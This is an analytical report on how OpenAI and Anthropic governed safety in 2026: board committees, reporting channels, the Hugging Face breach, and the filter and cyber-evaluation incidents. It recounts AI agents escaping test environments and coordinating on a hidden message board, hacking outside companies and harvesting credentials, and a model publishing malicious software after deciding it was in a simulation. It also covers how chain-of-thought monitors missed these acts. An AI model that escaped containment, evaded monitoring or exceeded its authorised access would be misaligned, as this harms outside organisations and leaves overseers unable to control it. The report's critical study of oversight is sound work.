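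A document explaining how a company complies with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU's code of practice can cover less than the company's full policy without replacing it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains in effect. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that OpenAI paused some training and evaluation in 2026 when its model Astra approached critical capability in cyber operations.

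Under SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it fails to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, but not if it breaks the stricter promises in its other framework. The Safety and Security Committee is therefore the obvious body to hold the company to those promises, and it has the power to do so because it can demand more than either framework requires. The Safety Advisory Group can't do this because it answers to leadership.

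The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. By September 2026 OpenAI had not updated it for seventeen months, despite a commitment to review it at least once a year. It doesn't mention the PBC or the committee's power to require mitigations. More seriously, OpenAI had planned to work out the safeguards for critical capabilities in a later update, before any model reached that level. It then classed Astra as critical in cyber operations and began releasing it without the update. OpenAI had announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework, and it described several measures for Astra, including isolated testing and tighter limits on access to tools. But whoever reviewed Astra for the committee had to judge these measures without a finished standard.

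### Whether the committee can discipline anyone

The committee's published powers cover models, releases and safety processes. Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's summary of its terms gives the committee authority to warn, demote, fine or dismiss a person. The committee could affect someone indirectly, for instance by refusing to approve a release until a different manager is in charge of monitoring. That would be remediation, even if the replaced manager experienced it as punishment.

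The committee's power over work before a release is less clear. It oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, and its approval right might cover a dangerous test or training run. But the agreements expressly mention only halting a release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. The unpublished contract and the resolution of September 2024 may settle this, and could conceivably give the committee powers over staff as well.

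To sanction a senior executive, the committee would have to go through the nonprofit's full board. That board can replace the PBC's directors, and the new directors could then dismiss the chief executive. The agreements preserve this route, but it requires the kind of decision that the board could not sustain in 2023.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 wrote to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group about their treatment because these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety". Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), argues that the company is less safe when employees are afraid to speak. The committee could treat this as a question about OpenAI's safety practices, but no published document gives it the power to reinstate the three or penalise whoever dismissed them.

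## The Hugging Face breach: what OpenAI did with the warnings and afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, which are models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own, were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see what they were capable of. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the six weeks before the attack, and each time the work continued or resumed within days.

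Most of what the public knows about those warnings comes from OpenAI, mainly from its *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals mostly with 7 to 13 July and excludes the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. It therefore provides independent evidence about the attack, but not about how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings.

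### From the first message to disclosure

| Date (2026) | Event | Who at OpenAI noticed | Who could have stopped the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents, the first on an improvised message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said | Staff running the training, had they known |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet when they should not | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and some of the internet access | Probably the same staff; OpenAI does not say who had the authority |
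| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity on the internal network | On-call responders, who trace it to ExploitGym | Responders advise that stopping is not required; OpenAI does not say who made the decision |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity crashes an internal service | Responders, who find that agents had taken control of the service | Responders, who take it offline, repair it and rebuild it |
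| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | Not stated | Whoever approved the restart; OpenAI does not name them |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody | Staff running the evaluation, had they known |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI, which asks the next day whether its own data is affected | Nobody at OpenAI yet links the attack to its tests |
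| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and then to Hugging Face | Responders, then executives | Responders, who stop the evaluation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The whole company | Management, which has already begun to shut down the models involved |

Public information does not show whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about any event in the table before 21 July. In its disclosure that day, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls and their impact.

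### What staff did with each warning

The late-May sighting mattered more than an ordinary security fault because the models were still in training. The agents that later drove the attack came from a research model that OpenAI trained while the message board and the internet access were available. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run and that training had reinforced the behaviour. Halting the run in late May might have prevented some of this learning as well as closing the gap in the network. OpenAI does not explain what the team did with its observation.

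On 27 June the responders got the diagnosis largely right. They linked the alert to agents in the ExploitGym evaluation, which were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into the wider network. But they advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI does not explain why. The responders may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

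A week later the agents' activity crashed that service. This time the responders opened a security incident and found that agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. One team had seen the board in late May, and the company's responders had identified it on 27 June. Either nobody passed these findings on, or the leaders received them in a form they didn't recognise as important.

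The repair therefore fixed the software flaw but did not address the agents' behaviour. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July (UTC) agents were on the internet again. By that evening they had a new board. METR found that more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours, and that roughly 1,200 eventually sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers and copying private data, including source code. Extending the 5 July halt until someone had worked out why the agents were cooperating would very likely have prevented this.

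The two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should" have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An OpenAI employee had already told Time in July that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, quoted that remark in a letter demanding answers from the company.

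It would be unfair to blame the SSC for not acting on information it may never have received. If the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board, part-time directors were unlikely to. The crash is different, because by 5 July staff had established that agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", so such an event falls within its remit, although it is unclear whether the committee can stop a test as well as a release. But OpenAI's published procedures did not require anyone to tell the committee about such an event.

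### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. These monitors covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI says the system it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably slightly overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved them after the attack using what it had learned from it.

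The alert that did lead to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, and in those five and a half hours agents read hundreds of OpenAI's stored credentials. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

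Hugging Face's disclosure came before OpenAI's first halt, but according to OpenAI, it did not cause the halt. The responders had begun shutting down the evaluation before anyone connected it with the attack. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion on its side several days earlier.

### What OpenAI halted and changed

The breach clearly prompted the first emergency measures. Responders blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July and cut off most of the research environment's internet access. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that the family of research models behind the attack was shut down, but staff found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. The technical report attributes these steps to responders and to the company, with teams reporting regularly to executives.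 OpenAI later let some research resume, case by case and under tighter restrictions. It has moved the research model to restricted storage.

The August pauses were larger and had a second cause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyber operations. It slowed Astra's release. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

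OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names both the breach and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening safeguards. But the company told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model crossed the critical threshold. OpenAI maintains that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But a different research model from Astra's family regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

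OpenAI describes the pause as its own decision without naming the person or committee that made it, though the Preparedness Framework assigns such decisions to leadership. The restrictions did not last long. On 26 August OpenAI said it was keeping the largest run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the run two days later and began releasing Astra in September. Other work stayed paused until staff had moved it to more secure systems.

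The new monitoring rules are probably the most useful change, because uncertainty about a serious alert should now lead staff to pause the activity. On 27 June, the responders let the evaluation continue because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, uses tools. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers all tool use. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

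Two things could weaken this. First, OpenAI "expects" a pause but doesn't describe any consequence for a responder who lets the work continue. It is also still building the system that would automatically shut down an evaluation if nobody answers the page. Second, the monitors depend on models writing out their reasoning in a form that others can follow. Not For Private Gain cites, as a rumour, a press report that Astra uses a technique that makes it more capable but harder to monitor. In his letter, Blumenthal similarly complained that OpenAI was making changes that would make future investigations harder.

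OpenAI is also rewriting its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The revised plan is meant to set out what model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause work or approve restarting it. The need to clarify these "decision rights" suggests they were unclear in June and July, which would help explain why OpenAI's account names nobody who decided to let the evaluation continue. The planned changes concern staff and do not include a rule on when an incident must go to the SSC.

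A further pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got round a restriction on internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place.

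Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised.

All of these measures are remediation. OpenAI's technical report records no sanction against any person or team. The company later dismissed researchers who had worked on the investigation, but it said this was because they had mishandled sensitive information.

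### Internal enforcement, or a response to exposure

There is a reasonable case that the pauses show internal enforcement working. In 2025 OpenAI wrote a rule about what it would do if a model became too capable. When its own tests suggested in August 2026 that Astra had reached that point, it held back training at considerable cost. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. By contrast, the two delays Kolter had testified about in May concerned releases, which a company can postpone while its researchers keep working.

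Critics can reply that OpenAI had the same framework and mostly the same people in June. Staff saw the message board in May and identified it again in June without stopping the work, and the crash in July interrupted the cyber evaluations for about two days. The pauses that lasted weeks came only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an attack and OpenAI had admitted to it. On this reading, the prospect of public blame led the company to act.

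The order of events can't show whether OpenAI was responding to the harm or to the publicity, because both had grown. Breaking into another company is much more serious than crashing an internal service, so a company that responded in proportion would pause for longer even without outside attention. OpenAI's own explanation of the August pause also makes it weaker evidence about incident reports than it seems. If the new safeguards were mainly about Astra, the pause shows that OpenAI will act on a written commitment when a model crosses a threshold, but not that an engineer who reports a containment failure can get the work stopped. The best evidence on that point is still what happened on 27 June, when the report was accurate and the evaluation continued.

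The September decisions are better evidence in OpenAI's favour. The pause was broader than the one in August and, if the Press Trust of India's account is right, it followed an event in one of OpenAI's own training runs, with no victim having gone public first. OpenAI also dropped the release date for GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed an internal test. By then, someone at OpenAI was treating this kind of behaviour as a reason to stop, which the responders in June had not done. But a senator was also demanding answers by September and the press was following every incident, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have been as strict with less outside scrutiny.

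These decisions also provide little evidence about the SSC. In July OpenAI promised to review the incident with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group after finishing its own investigation. In the technical report a month later, it wrote that the investigation and repairs had "been subject to review" through its safety governance processes, and described in general terms what the two bodies do. It did not report any finding, objection or condition from either body. Management made the visible decisions and was also responsible for the failures that made them necessary.

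The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures address the cause, a question outside the scope of METR's own work at OpenAI. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI restarted its largest training run 40 days after it began stopping the ExploitGym evaluation.

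## Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its own safety policy

Anthropic's rules are more specific than OpenAI's about who must hear of a reported breach. Its reporting channel covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A designated officer receives the reports, and the company has committed to telling its board about every one, including those that prove unfounded. Anthropic disclosed several serious safety failures in 2026, and no public account traces any of them to a report through this channel.

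### From the hotline to the board

Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025. Under that version, an employee who suspects a breach can report it anonymously through a hotline run by Navex, a compliance company. The hotline gives her a password so she can return to add documents or answer questions without giving her name.

A case manager handles the report, which by default goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member who implements the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the report is about the RSO, it goes to Anthropic's President instead. Anthropic then decides whether to investigate. The board receives periodic updates.

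AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, pointed out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy because it leaves out violations of the law and misconduct unrelated to the RSP. Anthropic says it handles those under other policies, which were not yet public. AIWI also read the policy as open to research partners and outside organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, although Anthropic wrote it for employees and directors.

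The narrow scope is a problem for anyone who finds a hazard the RSP doesn't address. The RSP concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no separate category for cyberattacks, which the blogger thezvi (2026) calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. An employee who discovered that a model had broken into a real company during a test might therefore have struggled to name a rule that anyone had violated. She could have posted in Anthropic's general forum for concerns, but the commitments to investigate and to update the board apply only to the noncompliance channel.

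### What changed in 2026

Anthropic has published two versions of the reporting policy. It released the later one to staff in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March, according to its log of changes to the RSP (Anthropic, 2026). The update added reporting channels and aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect that month. It also let employees ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. That should help an engineer who notices a disabled filter but doesn't want to accuse a colleague before knowing whether it matters. But an inquiry may not count as a report, in which case the board need not hear about it.

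Section 4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, sets the requirements for the reporting process. Staff can report anonymously or by name and can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, documenting its findings and protecting the reporter from retaliation. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and may also notify the public.

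These terms are stronger than the December policy's. They replace "periodic" with "quarterly", which sets a deadline, and they require a report about the RSO to reach at least one member of the board rather than the President. However, they don't require that director to be independent of management, so an executive who sits on the board would qualify.

The quarterly update is probably the most valuable of these rules. If an RSO wrongly dismissed a report, the directors would still learn of it within about three months and could ask why it led to no action. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no equivalent. Prompt notice is a weaker safeguard because the company must first decide that the report is true and that the risk is material.

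### An officer who reviews his own work

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer receives and addresses reports that someone has broken the Responsible Scaling Policy. The same officer decides what the policy means in doubtful cases, proposes changes to it, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure that its implementation has enough resources.

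Reporting to the RSO is practical because the RSO understands the policy and can have a broken safeguard repaired. An ombuds could only pass the concern on, and a part-time director would first need a briefing on how the safeguard works. For an ordinary fault that nobody is trying to hide, the RSO may well be the best person to tell.

The arrangement works much less well when the fault reflects on the RSO. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from tens of thousands of contractors. This was a failure in the policy that the RSO was responsible for implementing. But a report of it would have been about a software setting and some outside vendors, so it probably wouldn't have counted as a report about "the conduct of the RSO". In that case, the special route would not have applied, and the RSO could have handled a complaint about the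 results of their own work.

This is worse because the RSO makes the judgement calls on how to apply the RSP, and many duties in the policy begin only once Anthropic has reached a conclusion of its own. For example, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. An employee who thinks the analysis is late must first persuade the company that it should have made the determination.

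The alternative recipient only partly helps with this. The chief executive and the RSO jointly approve each Risk Report, Anthropic's regular public assessment of its models' dangers, and make the final decision on any deployment plans that follow from it. A complaint that such a decision broke the RSP is therefore also a complaint about the chief executive, and the RSP has no special route for that case. The other executive on the list of recipients presumably works for the chief executive, and unless Anthropic substantiates the complaint, the board may not hear of it until the next quarterly update.

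The RSP also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or protect the RSO from dismissal. The position looks much like a senior management job by the tests Caputo drew from independent agencies. The RSO has considerable authority over deployment, but would have no published protection after using it against the chief executive.

### Penalties for retaliation, but not for the breach

The December policy names penalties for retaliating against someone who makes a report and for breaking the reporting policy itself, but it has no scale of penalties for breaking the RSP. A manager who punishes an engineer for reporting a disabled safeguard therefore faces clearer penalties than the manager who disabled the safeguard.

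Anthropic promises in its RSP to respond to a substantiated breach with "appropriate and proportional corrective action". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the same words, and neither document specifies what that action would be. A fixed scale of penalties would have drawbacks, as people might hide their own mistakes, and many breaches probably result from several teams' assumptions rather than one person's decision. But Anthropic could name who decides on discipline without fixing the penalty in advance, and the RSP doesn't do so.

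The RSP protects one route that bypasses management, which is going public. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Someone whose complaint leads to no action can therefore make the matter public without breaking such an agreement, although they may still have duties of confidentiality.

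In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had found four shortfalls in its own compliance during the RSP's first year. Staff had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk.

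In three of the four cases, Anthropic's response included a change to the policy. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the wording about test tasks, and noted that it could not yet measure the safety margin with confidence. For the missing techniques, it began tracking the gaps systematically. Each change is defensible, since a deadline should not lead to rushed tests. But the changes are a less reassuring precedent for enforcement, because the company that missed the target could also change it.

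Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, the board approves them, and Anthropic publishes a record of the changes. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but does not assess whether the resulting decisions were safe.

### The pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, until February 2026, the RSP contained a much larger commitment, to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic's reason, repeated in the current text, is that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

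Two narrower commitments to delay have replaced it. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and it requires Anthropic to match their precautions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models met neither condition, so neither commitment currently requires it to delay.

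This changes what an employee can report. Under the earlier versions, an employee who saw the company continue without the required safeguards could report a broken promise. Now the employee would usually have to show that Anthropic had failed to disclose the danger or follow a procedure. The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets Anthropic's targets for better safeguards, would not help much either, because the RSP describes these targets as public goals rather than hard commitments.

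When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either follow the description or track and report any noteworthy deviation, generally in the next Risk Report. So for many safeguards, a lapse that the company finds and later reports may not breach the policy. Under the RSP, Anthropic separately plans to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

However, the old pledge was less protective than it sounds. Anthropic's contractor filters were off for about nine months while it was in force, and nobody paused anything, apparently because nobody with the authority to do so knew. A promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate works only if the company can tell when they are. In the Risk Reports introduced by version 3.0, Anthropic must at least review its earlier claims, and it disclosed the gap in one of these reports.

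Thezvi objects that companies change their thresholds too readily. He expects Anthropic, or any other leading developer, to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August Risk Report then found that Anthropic's models might give significant help to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the revision tracks the threat more accurately, and it may. But an employee who thought the models had crossed the old threshold would no longer have a breach to report.

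### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects directors, and the RSP gives it several other powers, some added in April 2026. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly and send it each Risk Report with the internal feedback on it. The trust can request an outside review of a report and must approve the choice of reviewers. It can also require such a review by judging that the public version leaves out too much, but only if the report covers a highly capable model.

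The RSP gives the trust a veto only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers would create the same dangers anyway. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. The board must consult the trust on amendments to the RSP but does not need its approval.

None of these powers concerns individual reports of noncompliance. The quarterly updates go to the board, and the RSP does not require Anthropic to share them with the trust. The trustees could ask the directors they elected about such reports, but an employee has no guarantee that her complaint will reach the trust, the only body at Anthropic whose members have no financial stake.

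The trust had not requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report when it came out, The Next Web and thezvi noted. It had gained the power to do so less than four months earlier, and this was the first regular Risk Report since then. But the trustees had a specific reason to request a review. Anthropic had asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft against internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, Claude found the draft largely faithful but objected that the company had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models were aligned. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

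A review by Claude has limits because Anthropic trained Claude, and this one took 24 minutes. Under the RSP, an outside reviewer would normally see the redacted material, unless a legal reason prevented it, and could publish an opinion on whether the redaction was justified. The RSP didn't require an outside review in August because none of the models was highly capable. Unless Anthropic volunteered for one, the incident could get an outside review under the RSP only if the trust requested it.

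### 133 million exchanges without filters

Anthropic trains its models partly on conversations and ratings from contractors, who work through what it calls human feedback platforms. In May 2025 it released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but these classifiers did not run on the contractors' traffic until April 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers and had produced about 133 million exchanges.

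The cause was a setting meant for internal use that switched off both blocking and logging, so the exchanges never reached the systems that review suspicious use. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. The company acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

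The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic found the gap. The company missed it for eleven months, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also points out. The gap closed in the same month that an outside tip led Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. Investigating the tip may have exposed the gap, but no account of the report makes that connection.

Once Anthropic learned of the gap, it had to search the raw transcripts because it had no logs. It ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations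 could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

That conclusion is plausible but depends heavily on Claude's judgement. People read fewer than a tenth of the flagged transcripts, and The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading the 757 from Anthropic's own teams. A contractor who spread a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions might not have triggered a flag. Anthropic also acknowledged that it now thinks similar failures it doesn't know about are more likely than it had thought before.

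In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of the protections, but thousands of contractors had unintended exemptions at the time. In August, Anthropic raised the February rating to "low" and acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk.

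There is a good argument that the gap broke the RSP. The 2024 version allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, but it still required access controls and monitoring. The contractors were weakly vetted, and their activity was not logged. If an employee had reported this and Anthropic had substantiated it, the current RSP would call for corrective action, and for prompt notice to the board if the risk was material. It is unclear from The Next Web's account whether Anthropic treated the gap as noncompliance. The public learned of the gap about four months after it closed.

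### A tip from outside

Anthropic learned of the other problem on the feedback platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model, and used it to run models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content.

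Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or reached customer data. The repair was fast and thorough, but Anthropic learned of the access by luck, because an outsider knew about the flaw and decided to tell the company.

It is harder to say whether the exposure of Mythos Preview breached the RSP than whether the eleven-month gap did. Someone can steal a key even from a company with reasonable protections. But these contractors got a model with its biological safeguards off, so the theft did more damage than it should have.

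### Break-ins during cyber evaluations

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The misconfigured tests gave the models internet access when they were supposed to be in a simulation. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

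Anthropic found these incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later acknowledged that this method had missed a set of transcripts, which it came across in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and notified everyone affected by the four incidents (Anthropic, 2026).

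| Incident | Started | How Anthropic learned of it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters off for contractors | May 2025 | Not explained in The Next Web's account | Up to eleven months |
| Contractors with an API key | Spring 2026 | Outside tip in April | Several weeks |
| Three cyber evaluation incidents | April 2026 for the earliest | Transcript review that began on 23 July | About three months for the earliest |
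| Fourth cyber evaluation incident | January 2026 | Preparation of transcripts for METR in August | About seven months |

In at least three of the four rows, something outside Anthropic prompted the discovery. The first two cyber searches are the most revealing, because the evidence was already in Anthropic's own transcripts. Thezvi concludes that this casts doubt on the company's wider safety case, which relies partly on the claim that its monitoring would notice a model behaving badly. Monitoring of internal use was fairly extensive by July, but researchers read only about 50 cases a week. AI monitors flagged suspicious actions, and a further automated stage filtered out most of the flags before researchers saw them.

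There is no public record that an employee had reported any of these problems through the noncompliance channel. That is weak evidence about whether the channel works, since the reports are confidential and Anthropic doesn't publish the quarterly updates to its board. The simpler explanation is that few employees, if any, knew about the problems, because for most of these months nobody was looking where they occurred.

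### Pauses without penalties

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said that in response to the cyber incidents it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of AI agents. It was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and it asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safe practices.

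The pauses were narrower than OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in mid-August that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, although it had no plans to release a new internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. The RSP does not seem to have required the pauses, since its commitments to delay didn't apply. Since April, though, it has stated explicitly that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and management chose to do so at its own discretion.

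In August Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the disclosures about cyber evaluations. The company believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but chose the higher one because it was less certain. According to The Next Web's account of Claude's review, senior people had argued on both sides. The change is modest, but it shows that incidents could alter an official conclusion despite some internal resistance.

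No sanction has been made public, and the accounts of the August Risk Report do not mention any discipline for the people who configured the contractor platforms, their managers, or the contractors who used the API key. Anthropic may have disciplined someone privately, as companies often do, or it may have decided that nobody was personally at fault. The second possibility is plausible because several teams could each have assumed that somebody else was checking the setting.

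In a follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), members of Congress criticised Anthropic's account of the cyber incidents. They objected that the earliest incident the company had described to them went undetected for about three months, and that the review of transcripts did not begin until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They saw no evidence that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. They were also troubled by the reasoning of Mythos 5, which stated that publishing its package would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The members had earlier asked Anthropic about evidence other than transcripts, because a model's written reasoning may not reliably reflect what it is doing.

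## Employees who reported concerns at OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. They deny this and believe OpenAI punished them for their work on safety. There is no public record of a court, agency or outside investigator ruling on either account. The case matters for all the bodies described so far because directors and responsible officers depend on employees being willing to report problems to them.

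### The three dismissals at OpenAI

There is no public sign that any of the three had filed a formal incident report. They disagreed fairly openly with how OpenAI designs its models and how much it shows outsiders. By August 2026 Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that would hide a model's chain of thought from people. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak, the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said he had complained internally that METR would get too little access. Wang had signed an open letter calling for slower AI development.

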